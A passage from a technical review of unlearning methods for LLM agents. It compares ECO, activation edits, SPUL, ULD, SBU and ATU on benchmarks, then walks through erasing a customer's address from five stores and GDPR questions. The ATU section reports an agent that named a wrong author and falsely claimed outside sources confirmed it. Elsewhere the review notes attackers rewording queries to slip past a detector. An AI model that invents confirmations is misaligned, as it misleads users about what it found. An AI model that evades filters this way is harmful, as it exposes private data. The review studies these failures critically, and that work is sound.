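The number of failures ECO caused varied greatly between models and storage places. On Mistral, 5% of record runs failed with ECO and 4% without it, and ECO scored 0.910. On Qwen, about half the record runs failed with or without ECO, so it scored 0.878. But when the secret was in Qwen's prompt, ECO raised failures from none to 74% and scored only 0.233. When the secret was in Llama's prompt, ECO scored 0.700, barely above the 0.693 for doing nothing. An operator would have to test ECO on their own model and storage place before relying on it.

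These failures affect only questions about people whose data the agent should not reveal, because ECO lets all other questions through unchanged. A user who asks for Avery's date of birth should not get it either way, but a clear refusal would be more useful than a run that breaks down, especially if the user asked for several things and only one involved Avery. With the perfect list that ECO had in K-Bench, a program could return a fixed refusal without calling the model at all. K-Bench does not include this simple alternative, so its results cannot show whether scrambling the name is better than a fixed refusal.

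### The detector behind ECO's success

Yu and colleagues specified which questions concerned people in the forget set, rather than using ECO's classifier, and used a fixed pattern to find the name in each question. They acknowledge that the result is an upper limit on what this approach can achieve. A real product would have to identify the relevant questions automatically. It could reveal the secret if it missed one, and it would spoil an answer about someone else if it flagged the wrong question.

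Yu and colleagues' experiment with O3 shows the first drawback. With a perfect detector, O3 eliminated leaks from Llama's weights and scored 0.997, the highest K-Score in the comparison. This result is close to guaranteed in K-Bench, because switching off the adapter leaves a model that never learned about the invented people. They then made the detector less accurate. The table compares their results with a simple prediction that the agent leaks at its untreated rate of 0.682 on the questions about forgotten people that the detector misses. The measured values marked "about" come from the rounded improvement factors they give.

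| Detector accuracy | Leak rate predicted from missed questions | Measured leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 95% | 0.034 | about 0.038 |
| 90% | 0.068 | about 0.076 |
| 50% | 0.341 | 0.348 |

The prediction fits closely. In the last row, O3 still reduced leaks by 49% with a detector no better than chance. A detector that flags half of all questions at random will catch half of those about Avery, which is enough to halve the leaks. Yu and colleagues conclude from this row that O3 helps independently of its detector, but the experiment gives no reason to think so.

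The same calculation gives a rough estimate for ECO with a realistic detector. If the detector missed 5% of questions about forgotten people, Llama would leak from records on about 4% of those questions (0.05 × 0.855). That rate might be acceptable for casual users, but an attacker could keep rewording a question until the detector missed it.

False alarms could be the larger problem in everyday use. Suppose one question in 10,000 concerns Avery, and the detector is right 95% of the time, both on questions about Avery and on all others. It would then wrongly flag about 500 of every 10,000 questions. ECO would give the model a scrambled version of each. With K-Bench's O3, the model would lose everything in the adapter, including what it had learned about people it was supposed to remember.

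Liu and colleagues report much better detection than this, with no false alarms on TOFU. But they trained their classifier on the entire forget set, and their threat model assumes that attackers write prompts similar to the training examples. They also tested unusual prompts and attempts to bypass the safeguards, and found that simple additions to the training data improved detection. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* says that small language models like RoBERTa, which O3's detectors use, cannot effectively extract information from long and complex contexts. It suggests using the main model for detection instead.

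Detection is harder with an agent because the user's question may not contain the name. A user could ask who leads the bridge team and when that person was born. The agent would search for the team, find Avery's name in a passage and then look up Avery's record. A detector that checked only the question would miss the name, so the program would also have to check every tool result before the model used it to write the next call. K-Bench's questions all name the person directly, so its results do not cover this case.

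### Answers about the wrong person

A scrambled name can lead the agent to someone else's record. Yu and colleagues report that when secrets were in searchable passages or database records, most of ECO's answers to questions about forgotten people named another person and gave that person's true address, occupation or employer. K-Bench counts these answers as successes because its detector checks only for the requested value.

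This is a serious flaw in a privacy method. If a user asks for Avery's address and receives a stranger's, ECO has protected Avery by exposing someone else, and the user may believe that Avery lives there. Sometimes the stranger is another person whose data the agent should have forgotten. When Yu and colleagues counted these cases as leaks too, ECO's leakage on the two kinds of store roughly doubled, to between 0.11 and 0.16 on the scale that gives partial credit for part of a secret. They did not calculate a rate that includes all the other strangers, so the full extent of the disclosures is unknown.

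The secret also stays where it was, and the detector needs either a list of the people to protect or a classifier trained on their data. Even so, ECO's K-Score on Mistral's weights was 0.911, higher than the retrain reference's 0.871. FLAT's K-Score on Llama was also higher than the reference's.

### Why activation edits failed

LEACE changed nothing on Llama because every pattern separating forgotten from retained people was below LEACE's threshold of 0.01. The patterns had strengths between about 0.0001 and 0.001. In 18 of 27 checks, the pattern was stronger than randomly shuffled labels would usually produce, so there was often a faint signal that LEACE discarded.

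The benchmark's choice of people may be part of the reason. A concept such as a language or a subject affects many sentences in similar ways, but the 1,000 people in K-Bench's forget set have nothing obvious in common except being on the list, so a method designed to erase a concept has few shared features to target. Yu and colleagues say that their result applies only to the settings and layers they tried, and does not prove that no such direction exists.

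The other three edits changed the activations. The table gives their results on Llama as a leak rate followed by the share of failed runs. A partly leaked secret counts as a fraction of a leak in these rates, so most of the untreated values are somewhat higher than those in the table comparing ECO and StaR.

| Where the secret is | Untreated | RepE | Probe | R-LACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.769 (46%) | 0.749 (28%) | 0.000 (100%) | 0.015 (100%) |
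| Prompt | 0.307 (66%) | 0.310 (63%) | 0.433 (58%) | 0.242 (73%) |
| Searchable passages | 0.636 (48%) | 0.620 (48%) | 0.014 (97%) | 0.066 (51%) |
| Database records | 0.872 (9%) | 0.876 (9%) | 0.231 (80%) | 0.063 (50%) |

RepE hardly affected leaks. This seems to be because the direction it subtracted had little to do with which people the model should forget. In a control test, random noise of a similar size also changed leak rates very little. Yu and colleagues suggest instead that the model produces the relevant words after the layer where RepE acts. That explanation is hard to accept, since the model produces every word after that layer and an edit there can affect all of them.

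The probe and R-LACE could reduce leaks sharply, but only by damaging the agent. In 97% of the collapsed runs that Yu and colleagues inspected, the agent made a sensible plan to look the person up, but then wrote the placeholder "full name" from its instructions in the tool call instead of the person's name. The lookup returned nothing, and the agent repeated parts of its instructions until it reached the six-step limit.

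On searchable passages, R-LACE cut the leak rate to 0.066 with only slightly more failed runs, but it did so by stopping the agent from retrieving almost anyone's information. The rate at which the agent answered questions about people it was supposed to remember fell by 0.83. Across all three models and all four storage places, the largest reduction without serious damage came from the probe on Qwen's prompt, which lowered the leak rate from 1.000 to 0.870, too little for any operator to rely on.

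ECO also changes numbers inside the model, but only those for the name, and only in flagged questions. The activation edits applied to every question, so they needed to affect Avery and spare everyone else, and none did both. The comparison therefore reflects the benefit of a perfect list as much as the effect of where each method acts.

### Three further methods outside the weights

Yu and colleagues also tested three published methods, designed for secrets in the weights, on secrets in prompts, passages and records. SPUL places learned vectors before the question to steer the model away from forbidden content. ULD uses the difference between two models' scores to choose each token. GRUN also acts while the model runs. The table again gives leak rates on Llama, with failed runs in brackets.

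| Where the secret is | Untreated | SPUL | GRUN | ULD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.307 (66%) | 0.221 (67%) | 0.161 (86%) | 0.109 (89%) |
| Searchable passages | 0.636 (48%) | 0.464 (67%) | 0.425 (62%) | 0.087 (75%) |
| Database records | 0.872 (9%) | 0.838 (16%) | 0.719 (31%) | 0.075 (73%) |

SPUL and GRUN kept most answers about other people but left most of the leaks from passages and records. ULD suppressed leaks much more strongly, but it also reduced correct retrieval by 0.63 to 0.75 for the people it should have spared. On Mistral, ULD did better with searchable passages, reducing leaks from 0.450 to 0.265 with little damage. Leaks rose slightly with Mistral's records and both of Qwen's stores.

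These conditions were difficult for all three methods because Yu and colleagues reused versions fitted to a model with the secrets in its weights, then applied them to a model that had never learned the secrets. SPUL also ran without the part of its training that protects other answers. The results show that an operator cannot simply transfer these methods from the weights to a prompt or database, but not whether versions fitted to those places would work.

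SPUL's K-Score on Llama's prompt was 0.776, above ECO's 0.700, although SPUL removed less than a third of the leakage. The untreated agent already failed on two thirds of these questions and leaked relatively little, so a method could score well by changing almost nothing, which makes the K-Score a poor guide for choosing a method here.

### The missing comparison with deletion

K-Bench does not test the most obvious remedy for a secret outside the weights, which is to delete the biography from the prompt, the passage from the index or the record from the database. It compares ECO and the other methods with each other and with an untreated agent, but not with an agent whose operator has deleted the secret.

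Deletion would provide a standard for comparison for the other three places, as the retrain reference does for the weights, with much less compute. In K-Bench, each secret is in one known place, so removing it would leave the agent with nothing to retrieve. The leak rate should then be close to zero, apart from lucky guesses, and the agent's answers about other people should not change. A lookup with Avery's correct name would return no record, so the agent should also be less likely to give out a stranger's address than when ECO scrambles the name.

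Deletion might not prevent every failed run. When the activation edits caused empty lookups, the agent often repeated itself until it ran out of steps, so Llama may handle any missing record badly. K-Bench would need a deletion test to check this. If the agent failed just as often after a deletion, its response to empty results would explain most of ECO's 73%, but if it failed much less often, the scrambled name would be the likely cause. The test would also show whether developers need to teach the agent to say that it found no record.

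Because of this omission, the results do not show that an operator should choose ECO over deleting a record. Yu and colleagues conclude that only input corruption achieves selective forgetting, which is reasonable for the methods they tested, but those methods mostly have to work around a secret that is still there. K-Bench also requires each method to work in every storage place it can reach, and an operator with four separate deletion commands does not have to meet that requirement.

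ECO and similar methods are more useful when deletion is impossible or will take time, for example when the secret is in a model that the operator cannot retrain yet or on a website that somebody else controls. A company that rents its model cannot use ECO, so it would have to block names or filter tool results in its own program.

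## When one secret is stored in several places

A secret that an operator deletes from one store may reappear there later if it is copied back from another. This is more likely with agents than with ordinary software, because agents routinely read from one place and write to another.

### How copies spread and come back

A secret can spread to several places without anyone deciding to copy it there. Suppose Jordan Avery's address, 12 Mill Lane, starts as one field in a shop's customer database. When Avery asks the shop's customer-service agent about a late parcel, the agent looks up the record, and the program adds the address to the context. After the conversation, the program saves a summary to long-term memory ("Avery, 12 Mill Lane, prefers morning deliveries") and computes an embedding for it. A monitoring tool logs the whole run. Months later, a developer fine-tunes the model on logs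 of conversations that went well, and the address enters the weights.

A remaining copy can also restore a deleted one. If the operator clears the database field but not the memory, the agent reads the address from memory in Avery's next conversation. If it also has a tool for updating customer records, it may fill in the blank field. If the operator clears the memory but not the weights, the address can return through the backflow that Wang and colleagues describe. Scheduled imports and old training logs can restore other copies.

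Xu and colleagues use the term "split forgetting" for a deletion that succeeds in one place while another route still exposes the secret. They define what a request *r* has to cover as

Cl(*r*) = Seed(*r*) ∪ Desc(*r*) ∪ Restore(*r*)

Seed is everything that contains the secret directly, and Desc is everything made from it, such as summaries and cached replies. Restore is anything that could bring either back, such as a database snapshot. Restore is the easiest to overlook because no user can reach a snapshot through the agent.

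The definition specifies what an operator must clean but not how to find it. Without records of which copies came from which originals, the operator cannot claim that the list is complete. Xu and colleagues also do not allow the operator to drop a store from the request after failing to clean or inspect it.

### Synchronized Backflow Unlearning

Wang and colleagues propose a method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), that deletes from an agent's memory and edits its weights in one procedure. The memory part relies on a graph. Each raw memory is a node, and so is each summary, each reflection (a note the agent writes about past events) and each entry in a knowledge graph. Links run from a source to whatever the agent made from it. For a set of memories to forget, *D*<sub>F</sub>, the method collects every derived item that the links lead to:

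Dep(*D*<sub>F</sub>) = {*v* : a path runs from some *m* in *D*<sub>F</sub> to *v*}

The program then takes these steps:

1. It adds the identifiers of the target memories to a blocklist, and searches drop anything on the list.
2. It follows the links from the targets to the derived items.
3. It deletes items that depend only on the targets. If an item has other sources too, the program lowers a count of its links and keeps it. It marks affected reflections as outdated.
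4. It deletes the target memories and their vectors.
5. It rebuilds the vector index once the blocklist has more than 100 entries.

The formal definition of step 3 deletes everything in Dep(*D*<sub>F</sub>), but the written description keeps shared items to preserve information from other sources, which can leave the secret in place. Suppose one summary combines Avery's message about moving to Mill Lane with a later message about delivery times. Under the written description, the program would keep the summary, including the address, because the second message still supports it. To remove the address, the program would have to rewrite the summary from the second message alone, as in the memory experiments where new summaries removed the leftover codes.

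The blocklist has a gap too. It contains the identifiers of deleted memories, and if the agent saves the address again, the new entry gets a new identifier. The list therefore stops old entries from reappearing but does not recognise a fresh copy of the same fact. Preventing that falls to the second part of the method, which edits the weights by minimising

E<sub>R</sub> [−log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)] + λ*T*² E<sub>F</sub> [KL(*p*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *x*) ‖ *p*<sub>rand</sub>(· | *x*))]

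The first term is ordinary training on the retain set. The second pulls the model's answers to forgotten questions towards those of *p*<sub>rand</sub>, an untrained model with random weights. The temperature *T* flattens both sets of probabilities, and λ sets the balance between forgetting and retaining. Wang and colleagues choose this target because gradient ascent may leave the model confidently wrong, and they want it to be unsure instead. But a model retrained without Avery's data could still offer a plausible address, so a careful observer could notice a model whose token probabilities are almost random.

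SBU cleans the memory before training so that the model does not relearn the secret from retrieved text. This is sensible, but the loss as written contains only the question and the answer, so the order affects training only if the program adds retrieved memories to the question. Cleaning the memory first also helps if the agent keeps running during the update, because it could otherwise keep reading the old memories and copying them elsewhere.

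### Results on medical questions

Wang and colleagues tested SBU on II-Medical-8B, a medical language model. The agent had a memory of 2,000 entries and retrieved five per question. It had to forget 100 or 1,000 questions from medical question-answering datasets. The table shows the results for 100 questions from MedQA, a set of professional exam questions. The membership test, like MUSE's, checks for signs that the model was trained on the questions, and a score of 0.5 is chance level.

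| Treatment | Correct on forgotten questions | Correct on unseen questions | Membership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| NPO | 90.0% | 87.7% | 0.637 |
| SBU, memory part only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| SBU, weight part only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| SBU, both parts | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

The weight edit caused most of the forgetting. Adding memory deletion lowered accuracy on the forgotten questions by only 1.3 points, about as much as repeated runs differed, though it also brought the membership test closer to chance. Deletion had a clearer effect in a separate test of the memory, where accuracy on the forgotten MedQA questions fell from 78% to 14%, while accuracy on the retained ones rose slightly, from 54% to 56%. On the two other datasets, accuracy on the forgotten questions fell to 30% and 26%.

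A model that had never seen the forgotten questions should score roughly 90% on them, about the same as on other unseen questions. SBU's model scored 73%, so unlearning seems to have lowered its score further than retraining without those questions would have. The experiment is also a weak guide to erasing a private fact such as Avery's address, because someone can answer an exam question from general medical knowledge but can't work out an address that way.

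With 1,000 questions from another exam dataset, MedMCQA, SBU scored 0.500 on the membership test and the rival methods scored 0.508 or 0.509. SBU's result varied by 0.027 between runs, so the test could not distinguish SBU from the rival methods. Wang and colleagues also compare SBU with other ways of deleting from memory on 100 MedMCQA questions. SBU's row in that comparison is identical to its row in the 1,000-question test, so at least one of the two is probably a mistake.

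Backflow has been measured little. In one test, the agent stored questions and answers, used them, processed a deletion and then was asked further questions. Searches found the target memories every time before the deletion and never afterwards, but the main results do not include how often an agent saved a deleted item again, with or without SBU. Xu and colleagues accept the results as evidence that the two parts can work together in a controlled prototype, but not that SBU removes a target completely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their links may miss information passing between agents that share a knowledge graph.

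### Testing weights, memory and search together

The benchmark of Lin and colleagues tests how an unlearned model behaves when it is connected to a memory and a search tool. It uses two models that have unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors. The search tool covers a fixed set of local pages. The score is the percentage of word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. Each cell gives the score for forgotten authors, then for retained ones.

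| Model and method | Model alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KL term | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
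| Qwen3-8B, KL term | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

On Qwen, the KL method appeared to forget more than the other two methods in tests of the model alone, but it revealed the most in the complete agent. Anyone who chose a method by testing only the model would have picked the worst one for that agent. The agent called the search tool on 0.5% of questions about forgotten authors, so search results cannot explain the change.

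Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restores access to forgotten knowledge. That depends on whether the memory contained the forgotten authors, and their paper is inconsistent about this. According to a figure caption, neither the memory nor the search pages have any record of them, but the dataset description counts records for all 200 authors. The scores fit the caption better. Memory raised Qwen's average by about 26 points for retained authors and by less than 7 for forgotten ones, and Llama's by about 18 points and 1 point, respectively. A memory that covered both groups equally should have helped both about equally. However, one printed example fits the dataset description better: a model with memory correctly gave the profession of a forgotten author's mother, and the same model without memory did not. Until the contents of the memory are clear, the rise for forgotten authors is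 weak evidence that a second store brought the secrets back.

The search results are no easier to use. Search lowered scores for both groups on every model, and Qwen returned empty answers to between 24.5% and 58% of questions about forgotten authors. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can't use its search tool won't reveal much through it.

### Training an agent not to look for the answer

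Search did bring secrets back in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The experiments used RWKU, a benchmark about real famous people, and scored answers by how much of the reference answer they reproduced. After unlearning with NPO, the model Qwen-3-4B scored 44.6. When run as an agent, it scored 45.8 with its tools switched off and 68.6 with them on, so the tools caused nearly all of the recovery.

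Their remedy, Agentic Tool Unlearning (ATU), has two stages. The first is an ordinary weight edit such as NPO. In the second, the model practises as an agent with web search and local databases. It attempts each question four times, and another language model grades every attempt from the full record of the run. On questions about forgotten people, the grades are:

| Grade | What happened in the run |
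|---|---|
| +1.0 | The agent refused or gave an uninformative reply |
| +0.3 | The reply was ambiguous but did not clearly reveal the answer |
| −0.5 | The agent looked for the answer, but the answer did not appear |
| −1.0 | Information about the target appeared somewhere in the run |
| −2.0 | The final reply revealed the answer |

Training then makes attempts more likely if they did better than the average of their group of four. For attempt *i* with grade *R*<sub>i</sub>, the strength of the push is

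*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − mean(*R*)) / (std(*R*) + ε)

where std is the standard deviation of the four grades and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Questions about other people have a separate scale that rewards correct answers and penalises needless refusals. The model also practises 80 tasks with harmless tools, such as a calendar, so that it does not learn to avoid tools altogether.

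| Model and benchmark | NPO, no tools | NPO, with tools | ATU, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, RWKU | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, RWKU | 35.1 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, RWKU | 28.3 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B, MUSE books | 9.7 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MUSE books | 10.0 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

The second stage removed most of what the tools had added on four of the five rows. It still worked when Chen and colleagues replaced several search tools with similar ones. It did moderate damage to other knowledge on Qwen-3-4B, where the score for related people fell from 60.6 to 55.8.

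However, the agent still used a tool on 63.6% of forget questions after the second stage, down from 76.6% before it. Chen and colleagues measure leaks only in the final answer, so they would count it as a success if an address appeared in a tool result but nowhere else. Under K-Bench's any-channel rate, that would be a leak. ATU thus seems to have changed what the agent does with a search result more than whether it searches.

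An agent trained to forget a secret can give a false answer instead. In one example, a user asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, a book by H. P. Lovecraft. The agent ran an unhelpful film search, named Ramsey Campbell and claimed that outside knowledge confirmed it. The benchmark gives this answer credit as forgetting.

The result also depends on the grader and the prompt. Chen and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen3-8B, which agreed with human reviewers less often than the grading model they chose, and the score fell only from 68.6 to 60.0. When a prompt ordered the agent to retrieve before answering, ATU's score rose from 47.5 to 59.6, which was still much better than NPO alone, at 89.9.

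### Is this unlearning if the source stays public?

The second stage of ATU is suppression, not removal, because it deletes nothing from the web or the database. Comparing the agent with the retrain reference supports the same conclusion. A model that had never read about Stephen King would search for him when asked and repeat what it found. An agent trained not to do this behaves less like the reference, because it has learned to treat him as a special case.

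Chen and colleagues defend the goal on practical grounds. They consider a company that releases a model and cannot control the tools other people connect to it. If the company has a duty not to disclose something, it cannot rely on those people to block the source, so it trains the restriction into the model. They point out that citing a source does not satisfy that duty, though they do not claim that every sourced answer is a failure of unlearning.

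The defence works against ordinary users of somebody else's product but poorly against the attacker Chen and colleagues describe. That attacker chooses the tools and writes the prompts, so they can read the search results without needing the model's final answer, or run the search without a model. If the secret is public, the training mainly adds inconvenience and may replace a true answer with a false one.

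Training an agent to ignore a record makes more sense when the secret takes skill or persistence to find, for example when an agent would have to combine several obscure pages to learn where Avery lives. An agent that declines to do this offers some protection even though the pages stay online. It would be clearer to call this a trained limit on disclosure. An operator who owns the source should delete the record there rather than train an agent to ignore it.

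### One erasure request through five stores

Suppose Avery closes the account and asks the shop to erase the address. The agent's weights contain the address because the shop trained an adapter on old logs. The system prompt contains it in a worked example that a developer copied from a real conversation. It also appears in a complaint letter in the document index, the original record in the customer database, and the summary about morning deliveries in the agent's memory.

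The order below follows the direction in which the secret is copied from one store to another. The operator first stops new copies from forming, then cleans the stores that others copy from, and cleans the weights last, once all the text that might be used to train them is clean.

| Step | Action | Reason for doing it now | Test before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Map | Check who made the request, list every copy and run all the later tests once | A test that cannot find the address today will prove nothing after deletion | Each store's test finds the address |
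| 2. Contain | Pause imports, training and memory writes about Avery, and remove the address from tool results and replies | The agent would otherwise make new copies during the work | A trial conversation leaves no new copy in memory, logs or training files |
| 3. Database | Delete the address from the record and its live copies | Other stores copy from the database | A direct query by customer number, without the filter, returns no address |
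| 4. Prompt and documents | Put an invented person in the example, then delete the letter and its passages | Both supply text to new conversations | The address is absent from the model's full input and from the index, even after a trial import |
| 5. Memory | Delete or rewrite old conversations and summaries, with their embeddings and caches | The stores that could refill the memory are clean | A search of the memory finds neither the address nor a description of it |
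| 6. Logs and weights | Clean the training logs, train a new adapter from the original model and delete the old one | The new adapter can learn only from clean text | With no tools, prompt or memory, the model does no better on the address than one that never saw it |
| 7. Whole agent | Reconnect everything in a test copy and switch the filter off | Only a combined test can reveal a store missing from the list | No channel shows the address, including after a restart and a restored backup |

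The operator needs to keep the block on memory writes until step 6 is complete, even though the memory is clean after step 5, because the old weights still contain the address and the agent could save it again. If a new adapter will take weeks, the shop can finish the first five steps within days and leave the filter on until the adapter is ready. The shop has to redo step 7 after the next import and the next round of training, since either could use a file that nobody listed.

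The filter and the tests each hold another copy of the address. The operator should keep both copies where the agent cannot read them and delete them after the last planned retest.

Suppose the operator stops after step 3 and tests only the database. The query returns nothing, and the operator closes the request. When a user next asks where Avery lives, the agent reads the address from memory and answers. With five stores, at least one copy survives in 31 possible combinations. The database test passes in the 15 where the database copy is gone but another copy remains.

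Asking the agent for the secret is also not enough. Suppose the operator has cleaned everything except the weights. The agent looks up Avery, finds no address and replies that none is on file, so it passes the test. A week later the lookup tool times out, and the model gives the address from its weights. The empty record had masked the copy in the weights by giving the model another answer. K-Bench puts each secret in one place at a time, so it cannot detect this masking. The operator can avoid it by testing each store with the other four switched off, and then testing the complete agent.

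Xu and colleagues suggest reporting the share of known routes that an operator has tested, alongside the share that passed. If the five routes have equal weight, testing only the database covers 20%. This figure is useful mainly as a warning, because it depends on how the operator divides the routes and does not fall when a route is missing from the list.

### What the law asks of weights and ordinary records

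Article 17 of the GDPR applies to personal data wherever an organisation holds them, so Avery's request covers the database record, the prompt, the letter and the memory. Exceptions include invoices the shop must keep for tax, but the agent has no reason to read those. The shop normally has one month to respond. It must also notify anyone it shared the address with about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Xu and colleagues note that a reply from one of these recipients does not prove deletion.

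Regulators have disagreed about whether model weights contain anything to erase. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that nobody can assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone will extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or that queries will produce such data, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

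Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken the opposite position in a July 2024 discussion paper, which argued that a language model's weights do not contain personal data, so storing the model is not processing such data. Under that view, Avery could demand that the shop delete its records and stop the agent from outputting the address, but not that it change the weights. Training the model would still need a legal basis.

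Under Hamburg's position, filtering the agent's answers might be enough to deal with the weights. Under the Board's position, the shop would need evidence that people cannot get the address out of the model, and a test of final answers would not provide it. NPO on Llama would be hard to defend, because the model could still recognise the secrets in K-Bench. Hamburg's argument seems weakest for a model like the shop's, because the shop knows which customer records it used for training and may be able to retrieve them with a simple question.

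The Board's opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts, and later court decisions have not settled the matter. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the people concerned. This could matter for a company that receives a model without the customer list, but it helps the shop very little. In November 2025, two first-instance courts disagreed in copyright cases about whether a model contains copies of its training material. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich court found that song lyrics memorised in the weights were copies, while in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London found that the image model did not store copies of the photographs. Neither court was applying data-protection law. Italy's regulator did apply it when it fined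 OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but Xu and colleagues report that a court later set the decision aside.

The shop can avoid most of this uncertainty by training a new adapter, which is cheap and is enough under either view. A new adapter is not enough if the address is also in the original model, which the shop got from another company. The shop can then filter the address and pass on the request, but only the model's developer can remove the address from its weights.
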